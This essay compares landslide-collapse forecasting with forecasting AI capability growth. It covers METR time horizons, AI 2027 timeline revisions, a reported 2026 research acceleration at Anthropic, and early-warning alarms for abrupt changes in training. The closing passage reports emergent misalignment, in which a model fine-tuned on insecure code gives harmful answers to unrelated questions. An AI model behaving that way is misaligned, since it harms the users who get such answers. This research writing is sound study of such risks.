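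Researchers have also rescaled measurements to compare slopes that move at very different speeds. *Failure Prediction of Open-Pit Mine Landslides Containing Complex Geological Structures* reports that Chen and Jiang proposed a dimensionless inverse velocity because they thought engineers usually set thresholds too cautiously. Segalini and colleagues also rescaled the speeds in their database, and found that the resulting curve depended on α but hardly at all on A. Rescaling could prevent false alarms on slopes that naturally move fast. But Segalini and colleagues built their curve from landslides that were approaching collapse, so it can't show how often a slope follows the same curve and then stops.

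Records of earlier non-failures can help reduce false alarms. Intrieri and colleagues report that before an eruption on the flank of Stromboli in August 2014, the ground departed further and faster from its predicted movement than in earlier periods of high activity that had ended without such an eruption. At a copper mine, Carlà and colleagues worked out alarm settings from nine unstable slopes, four of which never collapsed. Four slopes that didn't collapse are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably, but they can reveal a threshold that would have triggered an alarm every time.

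## Does the growth of AI capability point to a date?

People who forecast AI often extrapolate from a single chart, much as slope engineers do from a record of movement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the chart, which plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the underlying test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

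A two-hour horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. The test has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the successful times to get each task's length. A model running as an agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which we can write as:

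p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two values imply a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would have had roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person nine hours.

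The horizon has grown quickly since then. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the example that opens AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Two and a half months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

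The doubling time has been shorter in recent years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's estimates as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. The 95 per cent intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, do not overlap, so the difference is probably real.

The horizons are much less certain than the doubling times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval was this wide because there were few very long tasks and the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable, so the November update added longer tasks.

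*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time, that would shift the date at which the trend reaches any chosen horizon by nearly five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data.

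### Exponential growth or something faster?

If we replace speed with the horizon in the growth law for slopes, steady doubling means α is 1, which gives no failure date.

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, there is a date. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each one after that is 10 per cent shorter. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 40 months. With r for the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the total is 4/r months and the exponent is:

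α = 1 + ln(1/(1 − r)) / ln 2

The table starts from a horizon of one 40-hour working week and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Each doubling shortens by | α | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 23 | 29 | never |
| 5% | 1.07 | 20 | 25 | 80 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 18 | 21 | 40 |
| 15% | 1.23 | 16 | 18 | 27 |

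The date when the horizon becomes infinite is very sensitive to r, which nobody knows well, but doesn't depend on the starting horizon at all. A model that could manage only one-second tasks would also reach an infinite horizon in 40 months if its next doubling took 4 months and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. This is a good reason to distrust that date as a forecast. The dates for a one-year horizon are much closer together, so people who disagree about the growth law can still roughly agree about the next year or two.

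The straight line that slope engineers usually fit would be badly misleading here. When α is 1.15, a tangent to the inverse horizon reaches zero after only 15 per cent of the time actually left, or about 6 months when 40 months remain. Steady doubling every 4 months gives almost the same answer, 5.8 months, whenever the line is drawn, so a forecaster using this method would keep predicting a singularity about six months away.

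It also takes a long time to tell the two kinds of growth apart. After one year, steady doubling has multiplied the horizon by 8, and doublings that each take 10 per cent less time than the last have multiplied it by about 10. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements, since the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spanned a factor of 12. After two years the difference is clear, at 64 against about 415, but only 16 of the 40 months remain.

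### What the data show

METR compared how well straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves fit data from models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date, fitted much worse than the exponential. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because there was no sign of levelling off and small changes in early data greatly change the predicted ceiling.

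*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a competing hypothesis and notes that METR treats an R² of 0.98 as strong evidence for exponential growth. As at Marano, other curves might fit about as well.

A more demanding test is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight growth curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated. The main score was the error on models released in the following six months. Sharifi and colleagues replayed old landslides for the same reason.

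Epoch AI used four measures of capability. One was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. Another was Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks. The other two were indexes it built from tests of mathematics and machine learning. Combining tests is necessary because models soon answer nearly every question correctly on any single one. For the mathematics index, Epoch AI jointly estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, assuming that a model's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between the two. This puts models that took different tests on the same scale.

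Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not identify the growth law.

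These descriptions lead to different forecasts. If progress sped up because developers found a new way to train models, the trend has changed pace once, as at the Jimingsi landslide, and the next doubling need not be any faster. If it sped up because better AI helps to build better AI, each doubling might well be faster than the last. The same few data points can fit either explanation.

The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration. Models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained them for those conditions. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

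Part of any acceleration could come from the tasks used to measure AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model improved at a constant rate, growth in its measured time horizon would speed up across the easier range and then slow down.

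*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes this objection further. We can say that temperature is rising exponentially only because each degree is the same size, and no measure of AI capability has units like that. Slope engineers don't have this problem because they measure movement in millimetres, which are all the same length. For AI, the growth law depends partly on the measure we choose. We can still forecast when a model will reach a 100-hour horizon on METR's tasks, but the point where the curve goes to infinity might not correspond to anything remarkable in the model.

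### Forecasts from the curve

The best-known forecast of this kind is Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Their supporting work included a superexponential curve for the time horizon, which rises faster than any exponential.

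Readers soon checked the curve against new models. In the LessWrong discussion that tdo started, one commenter pointed out that the 80 per cent horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025 on the superexponential curve. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the commenter considered strong evidence against the curve. Another commenter noted that scores on a coding benchmark were about ten percentage points below the scenario's figure for that month.

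The forecasters also graded their own predictions, which few of the slope forecasters in the earlier sections did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

Forecasts based on slower curves have also failed. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The forecast already assumed somewhat faster growth than the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra wrote that the forecast felt much too conservative. By November the reported horizon was a working week, at about the top of Cotra's range, although METR had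 changed the tasks by then.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has repeatedly revised its dates. One of its milestones is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to lay off all its software engineers. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the project now estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. It said that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon should grow superexponentially, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously.

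### The November 2026 update

The largest revision followed an 11-week outside investigation of Anthropic by METR, which examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the main figures. A combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

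METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.1 with METR's lowest estimate and 2.5 with its highest.

They then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

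| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's own figures on how far it has automated its work | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

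All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Most of the methods point to that year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them use data from the same company over the same few months. A mistake in those data would move many of the dates together. Successive forecasts also converged at Vajont during accelerations that did not end in collapse.

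Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' earlier model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason and reached no firm conclusion. When a measurement is that surprising, the model and the measurement may both be wrong, and we'd expect each to account for some of the surprise.

Outsiders can't easily check which it was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the public version of the chart and found that it fit quite well with a jump when a larger family of models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. METR had argued against a jump alone. This combination would still be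 an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This makes continued acceleration more plausible but doesn't determine the value of r. In the table, the time to infinity rises from 27 months to 80 as r falls from 15 per cent to 5.

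### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are tidier than the work in most jobs. Each is self-contained and has a clear measure of success. Like new hires, the people who set the human times had no prior knowledge of the project. METR warns that models do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

The November update tested this with tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error when a program can check the answer, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

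OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses figures from the company's own research staff, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

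The success rate doubled in seven months. Another doubling would take it to 92 per cent, and it can never pass 100. A common way to handle this limit is to use odds. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.9. Another increase by the same factor would take the rate to about 71 per cent by May 2027, and one more would take it to 87. Steady growth in the odds would therefore look like a slowdown on a chart of percentages. Two measurements aren't enough to show whether the odds are accelerating.

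Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the popular extrapolations are far too high. Naam estimates that the trend on METR's scale implied an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The gap widened between June and October.

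The gap at 80 per cent success probably exaggerates the difference. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible or badly specified, no model could reach 80 per cent. Naam responds in the essay to this objection and to the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. At 50 per cent success the gap is smaller but still large. OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon below four hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam is right that a horizon measured on tidy tasks shouldn't be read as a forecast for messy ones. It will take more than a few months of data to tell whether the messy tasks follow the same curve a year or two behind, or a slower curve.

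*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. Computing power, which corresponds to the load on a slope, has so far grown at a fairly constant rate. If that growth slows as OpenAI projects for its own computing power, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. But their model assumes that AI research cannot speed itself up without more computing power, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect that it will.

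Even a correct date for a capability wouldn't tell us when its effects will arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities. They accept that AI is transformative, and they want better evidence on whether it will automate its own improvement. Their argument is strong for effects that depend on many institutions changing how they work. A hospital, for example, has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a longer time horizon does little to speed this up. The argument is weaker for harms that need no institution's cooperation, such as an attack on a computer network, where the delay depends mostly on the attacker. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient for this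 kind of reason, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

### The population singularity of 13 November 2026

One well-known forecast of a finite-time singularity has just expired. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates, and on that date the curve went to infinity. With N for population and t for the year, it was:

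N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This corresponds to an α of about 2.01, so the inverse of the population fell in an almost straight line, as the inverse velocity of Fukuzono's model slopes did.

The curve had a mechanism behind it. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) explains that bacteria in a dish grow exponentially at best, but people can invent ways to support more people. If a larger population has more inventors, its growth rate rises as it grows. The argument that AI will accelerate AI research has the same form.

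The exact day was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Von Foerster also didn't expect the population to become infinite. He expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, as Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*.

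To stay on the curve, population growth had to rise from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2 per cent by the late 1970s and nearly 4 per cent by 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, when death rates had fallen quickly and birth rates were still high. Then people began to have fewer children, and by the mid-1970s growth was below the rate the curve required. בליזובסקי (2026), in *יום הדין שלא הגיע*, an article on an Israeli science site, notes that world fertility is now dropping below the level needed to replace the population.

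The population took much longer to diverge from the formula. For 1990 the formula gave 5.0 billion people, and there were about 5.3 billion. For 2000 it gave 6.9 billion, against an actual 6.1 billion, and for 2020 it gave 27 billion, against 7.8 billion. So for about 20 years after the growth rate began to fall, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing well. A plot of inverse population would have shown the change sooner, because its slope was already flattening in the 1970s.

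The population curve fit the past well, had a sensible mechanism, and gave totals that were close for decades after publication. It failed because the feedback between population and growth weakened, which nobody could have seen in the earlier data. This failure doesn't show that growth always slows in time, but it does mean AI forecasters should track each link in the feedback as well as benchmark totals, for example by checking whether a given speed-up in coding still produces the same speed-up in research.

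### No defined rupture

No particular failure occurs when a model's time horizon grows from a week to a month. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that the model succeeded half the time at tasks of any length, which would be strange but not a failure.

Forecasters therefore have to choose a threshold, and the choice affects the date as much as the curve does. Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The project's April update cut the required horizon from three years to one. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

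Mine engineers have the same difficulty whenever growth is exponential, but Zavodni and Broadbent could base their threshold on slopes that had already collapsed. Nobody has a comparable set of AI systems that became dangerously capable at known time horizons. The threshold for breaking into well-defended networks, for example, could be a time horizon of ten hours or ten thousand, and it would change whenever defenders improved their security. Growing capability brings AI systems closer to the threshold in either case, but the growth curve doesn't show how far they still have to go.

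## Do sudden changes during AI training give advance signs?

A single training run is one system that developers can measure as often as they like, unlike a series of released models. Some changes during training are abrupt. Most of the abrupt changes that researchers have studied are gains in ability, not breakdowns, but a method that predicted them might also predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability or turn harmful.

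### Grokking and induction heads

A neural network that groks memorises its training examples first and learns the rule behind them much later. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 97, where totals wrap around as on a clock with 97 hours. They used a fifth of the possible sums for training. After about 500 steps (updates of the network's weights), the networks got nearly all of those sums right. On the other sums they did little better than guessing until about step 14,000, when their accuracy rose sharply.

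Part of the change starts well before the test score moves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that other researchers analysed such networks and found that the circuit that does the addition grows gradually during the long wait. The score jumps when that circuit is complete, and the network then loses what it had memorised.

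The best-studied case in language models is the induction head, a circuit that copies earlier patterns. If a text contains A B C and later A B, an induction head finds the earlier A B and predicts C. It depends on a simpler circuit, the previous-token head, which marks each token (a word or piece of a word) with the one before it. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During that period, the models became much better at using earlier text, but their overall error curve showed only a small bump.

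### Are the jumps real?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. A year later Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring rule had produced the jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50 to 95 per cent, the score rises from 0.1 to 60 per cent, with 56 points of that gain coming in the second half of the improvement.

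Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps, because later work also found sharp changes in smooth metrics, in the errors on individual training examples and inside the models. Even a real jump can have gradual parts. In one controlled experiment, many attention heads (the components that look back at earlier text) slowly became better at copying, but their combined effect was abrupt. Researchers still can't say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a jump in the mechanism.

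When the metric produces a jump, tracking the probability of each correct token would have given plenty of warning. Forecasting a real jump requires some other sign, which methods that only detect abrupt changes don't supply. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, compared the text that models produce on either side of each point in training, and found that different prompts change abruptly at different times. But their comparison needs checkpoints from after the change, so it can't give advance warning.

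### Thirty forecasts of the same event

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, aimed to judge early signs of such changes by the standards of a real forecast, including lead times and false-alarm rates. The main experiment used small two-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on an artificial language in which stretches of text repeat. Thirty of them differed only in their random seeds.

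The event was the start of copying, defined as a model predicting repeated text better than new text by 2 nats at two measurements in a row. A gap of 2 nats means giving the right token about 7.4 times the probability. Copying started between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the previous-token head passed a set strength, and the alarms came in almost exactly the same order as the events (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the run, and every lead was between 825 and 1,125 steps.

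The training loss, which measures the model's prediction error, gave the same rank correlation of 0.977. But even with the best possible threshold, picked afterwards, the loss alarm had a median lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off 25 steps late, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the signals by rank correlation alone, and admits that this was a mistake, because an alarm that goes off during the event can still score well.

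The models began to copy slightly before the jump, but how early they did so had almost no correlation (−0.03) with when the jump came. Someone testing only what the models could do would have seen the first signs of the ability but could not have used them to predict when the rest would arrive.

The circuit has a modest advantage over a plain guess. All 30 events fell within a 1,750-step range, so a forecaster who had seen earlier runs with these settings could have predicted the middle of that range before training began, with an error of at most 875 steps. The circuit alarm cut the largest error to about 150 steps, but only after about 85 per cent of the wait had passed.

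Howe then stopped adjusting the rule, recorded it publicly, and tested it on new training runs. The rule predicted an event between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. All ten events fell inside that window on a wider model with less repetition in its training text, and nine of ten did on a new artificial language. Few of the slope methods in the earlier sections have passed a test like this, because researchers cannot produce landslides on demand.

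### Runs in which the ability could not form

Howe could also create negative cases, while slope forecasters have to wait for them to occur. Ten models in the main experiment were trained on text without any repetition, so they had nothing to copy. Another five had only one layer, and an induction head normally needs two. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

That result was partly luck. In the simple artificial language, the next token depends only on the current one, so looking one token further back doesn't help a model unless the text repeats. The previous-token head never formed without repetition, though Howe had expected it to form anyway and cause false alarms.

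So Howe designed a new language to trigger false alarms. In it, the next token also depended on the token before the current one, which made the previous-token head, which copying requires, useful even when nothing repeated. The head now formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, and the alarm went off falsely in every one, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The fix was an alarm that goes off only when the circuit and some early copying behaviour are present at the same measurement. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of the trap language. In ten runs where copying arrived, it put the events in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was enough alone. The behaviour by itself briefly gave a false alarm in two of those ten runs.

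The combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the study's experiments. By the same calculation as for the slopes that never failed, the true rate is below about 9 per cent. But most of the 33 were easy cases in which there was no reason for the precursor to form. The ten trap runs alone show only that the rate is below 26 per cent, and a different trap might set off the combined alarm too.

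### The alarm comes at 84 per cent of the wait

The fixed lead of 975 steps between alarm and event no longer held when the models learned at a different speed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long.

The ratio between the two times was much more consistent. Across 80 runs with different settings and languages, the alarm typically came at 0.843 of the time to the event, so the event came at about 1.19 times the alarm time. An alarm at step 5,000 would point to an event at about step 5,950. Howe noticed the pattern only afterwards, so the window for the next test, 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, was set before training began. In that test, five models were trained at a new learning rate, and all five events fell inside the window.

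The ratio rule carries over better to other settings than the fixed rule, but it is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule gives a window 300 steps wide and the ratio rule gives one 1,375 steps wide. The ratio rule's window is not much narrower than the spread of all 30 events in the main experiment. Nobody knows why the ratio is about 1.19. Howe hypothesizes that different things the model could learn compete for its updates.

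The forecaster waits for a known circuit to reach a threshold, then multiplies by a constant measured on earlier cases, without extrapolating an acceleration. Zavodni and Broadbent's rule for mine slopes has the same form, predicting collapse when a slope moves at about 52 times its speed at onset. Such constants hold as long as new cases resemble the earlier ones.

### Curvature before grokking

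Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used a sign that doesn't require knowing the circuit. We can picture a network's error as the height of a landscape and its weights as a position in it, so that training walks downhill. Xu takes two small batches of examples, A and B, and updates the weights with A and then B. Starting again from the same place, Xu uses B and then A. If the slope is the same everywhere, both orders end at the same point. If the ground curves, they usually don't, and the distance between the two end points measures the curvature:

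D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, and ηg_A and ηg_B are the updates from each batch. The alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level.

Xu tested this on two tasks: turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Among the runs that grokked, the alarm came before grokking in all 15 bracket runs and in 11 of the 12 command runs, and it missed the other one. Lead times ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps. Curvature also seems to play a part in grokking. Disturbances that increased it made grokking happen about a third sooner on the commands and about half sooner on the brackets, although a stronger disturbance stopped the command network from grokking. Suppressing the related updates delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks.

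The alarm gives little indication of when a run will grok, however. Three of the bracket runs raised it at step 1,000, but they grokked at steps 1,200, 10,800 and 44,000. Different learning rates explain much of that range, but not all of it. Two command runs with the same learning rate raised the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

For the command runs, Xu fits the lead as 0.149 times the grokking step raised to the power 1.18, with an R² of 0.99. A forecaster can't use this formula directly, because it needs the grokking step as an input. The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so it nearly equals the grokking step when the alarm comes very early.

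The length of the warning depends heavily on how grokking is defined. Xu's main analysis requires 98 per cent accuracy at three measurements in a row, and by that definition three of the bracket runs have leads of 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps. A later analysis defines grokking as the first time accuracy reaches 95 per cent, and the leads for the same seeds and learning rate shrink to 400, 1,200 and 800 steps.

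Xu also reports no false positives, but this means only that six comparison networks never grokked, not that the curvature alarm did not go off in them. In earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok. That is well past the tenfold rise the alarm requires, so it may depend on its absolute limit of 20 to avoid false alarms.

### Calculating the time that remains

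The closest thing to a slope forecast comes from Truong and colleagues, who calculated the remaining time from a measurement that changes throughout the wait. They tracked spectral entropy, which describes how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over the available directions. It is 1 if the spread is perfectly even and 0 if all the variation lies along one direction. In their networks it fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. They fitted this formula, where H is the entropy now:

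time left = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula gives about 4,700 steps at an entropy of 0.70 and about 1,300 at 0.65. It implies that entropy falls faster and faster as grokking approaches. In the terms used for slopes, α would be about 3.5.

But when Truong and colleagues tried to predict the time left from how fast the entropy was falling, they did worse than if they had guessed the average every time. They blame noise in the differences between successive measurements, which also affects forecasts based on slope. Smoothing might help, but for now forecasts have to rely on the distance to the threshold rather than on acceleration.

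Even the distance gives only a rough date. The 95 per cent range is about 6,000 steps either way, so a forecast of 4,700 steps could mean that grokking is imminent or more than 10,000 steps away. Truong and colleagues give a mean warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from the first forecast within 20 per cent of the true date, but nobody could have known that the forecast was this accurate until grokking occurred. The entropy threshold of 0.609 is also an average. Entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so an alarm set at the threshold would have come too late for some networks.

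One network crossed the threshold but never grokked, so like La Clapière it showed the precursor without the event. It was a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design than a transformer. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its accuracy on new sums was still close to zero after 80,000 steps. Its activity had concentrated on a few directions, as in the transformers, but not on the ones useful for modular addition.

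Theory also gives reason to doubt that an inverse-velocity plot would work here. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve on paper. The model has one useful feature and many irrelevant ones that it can use to memorise. When there are more training examples than irrelevant features, the weight on the useful feature follows a roughly logistic curve, so α starts at 1 and the curve levels off instead of going to infinity.

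Suppose the useful feature starts at 0.01 per cent of its full strength. Halfway through the time it takes to reach 50 per cent, it is only at 1 per cent. Someone who could measure the feature directly could predict the rest from its steady growth rate, as long as they knew where it would level off. That level depends partly on weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero. If weight decay is too strong, the feature grows exponentially at first but levels off too low for the model to reach the target accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob also show that different causes can produce similar learning curves, so a curve's shape alone isn't enough to identify what is delaying the rule.

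### Spectral signs and a failed confirmation

In *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derive another family of warning signs from physics. One is a version of heat capacity, which often peaks when a physical system changes state, such as when a liquid boils. They apply it to four kinds of sudden change in training. According to Howe, they report no lead times or false-alarm rates and don't compare the signal with simpler ones.

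Howe had reason to be wary of spectral signs after testing one on grokking. In 466 training runs, it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. When Howe repeated the test on fresh runs, the sign also appeared in networks that could not grok. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training procedure, not the approach of grokking. A long apparent lead time therefore means little until someone has tested the sign on runs where the change never happens. Hennick and Corlouer's signs measure something else, so they may not fail in the same way.

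Those 466 runs also showed that an alarm tuned on a developer's past training can fail when the training procedure changes. One forecaster combined several signals, including the overall size of the weights, and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. When Howe altered the training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked progress, the forecaster's median warning fell to zero. The change disrupted the same signals that had prevented false alarms. AI companies often change their training procedures, so they would need to retest such an alarm each time.

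### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. This resembles a slope failure more than grokking does, because something that worked has gone wrong.

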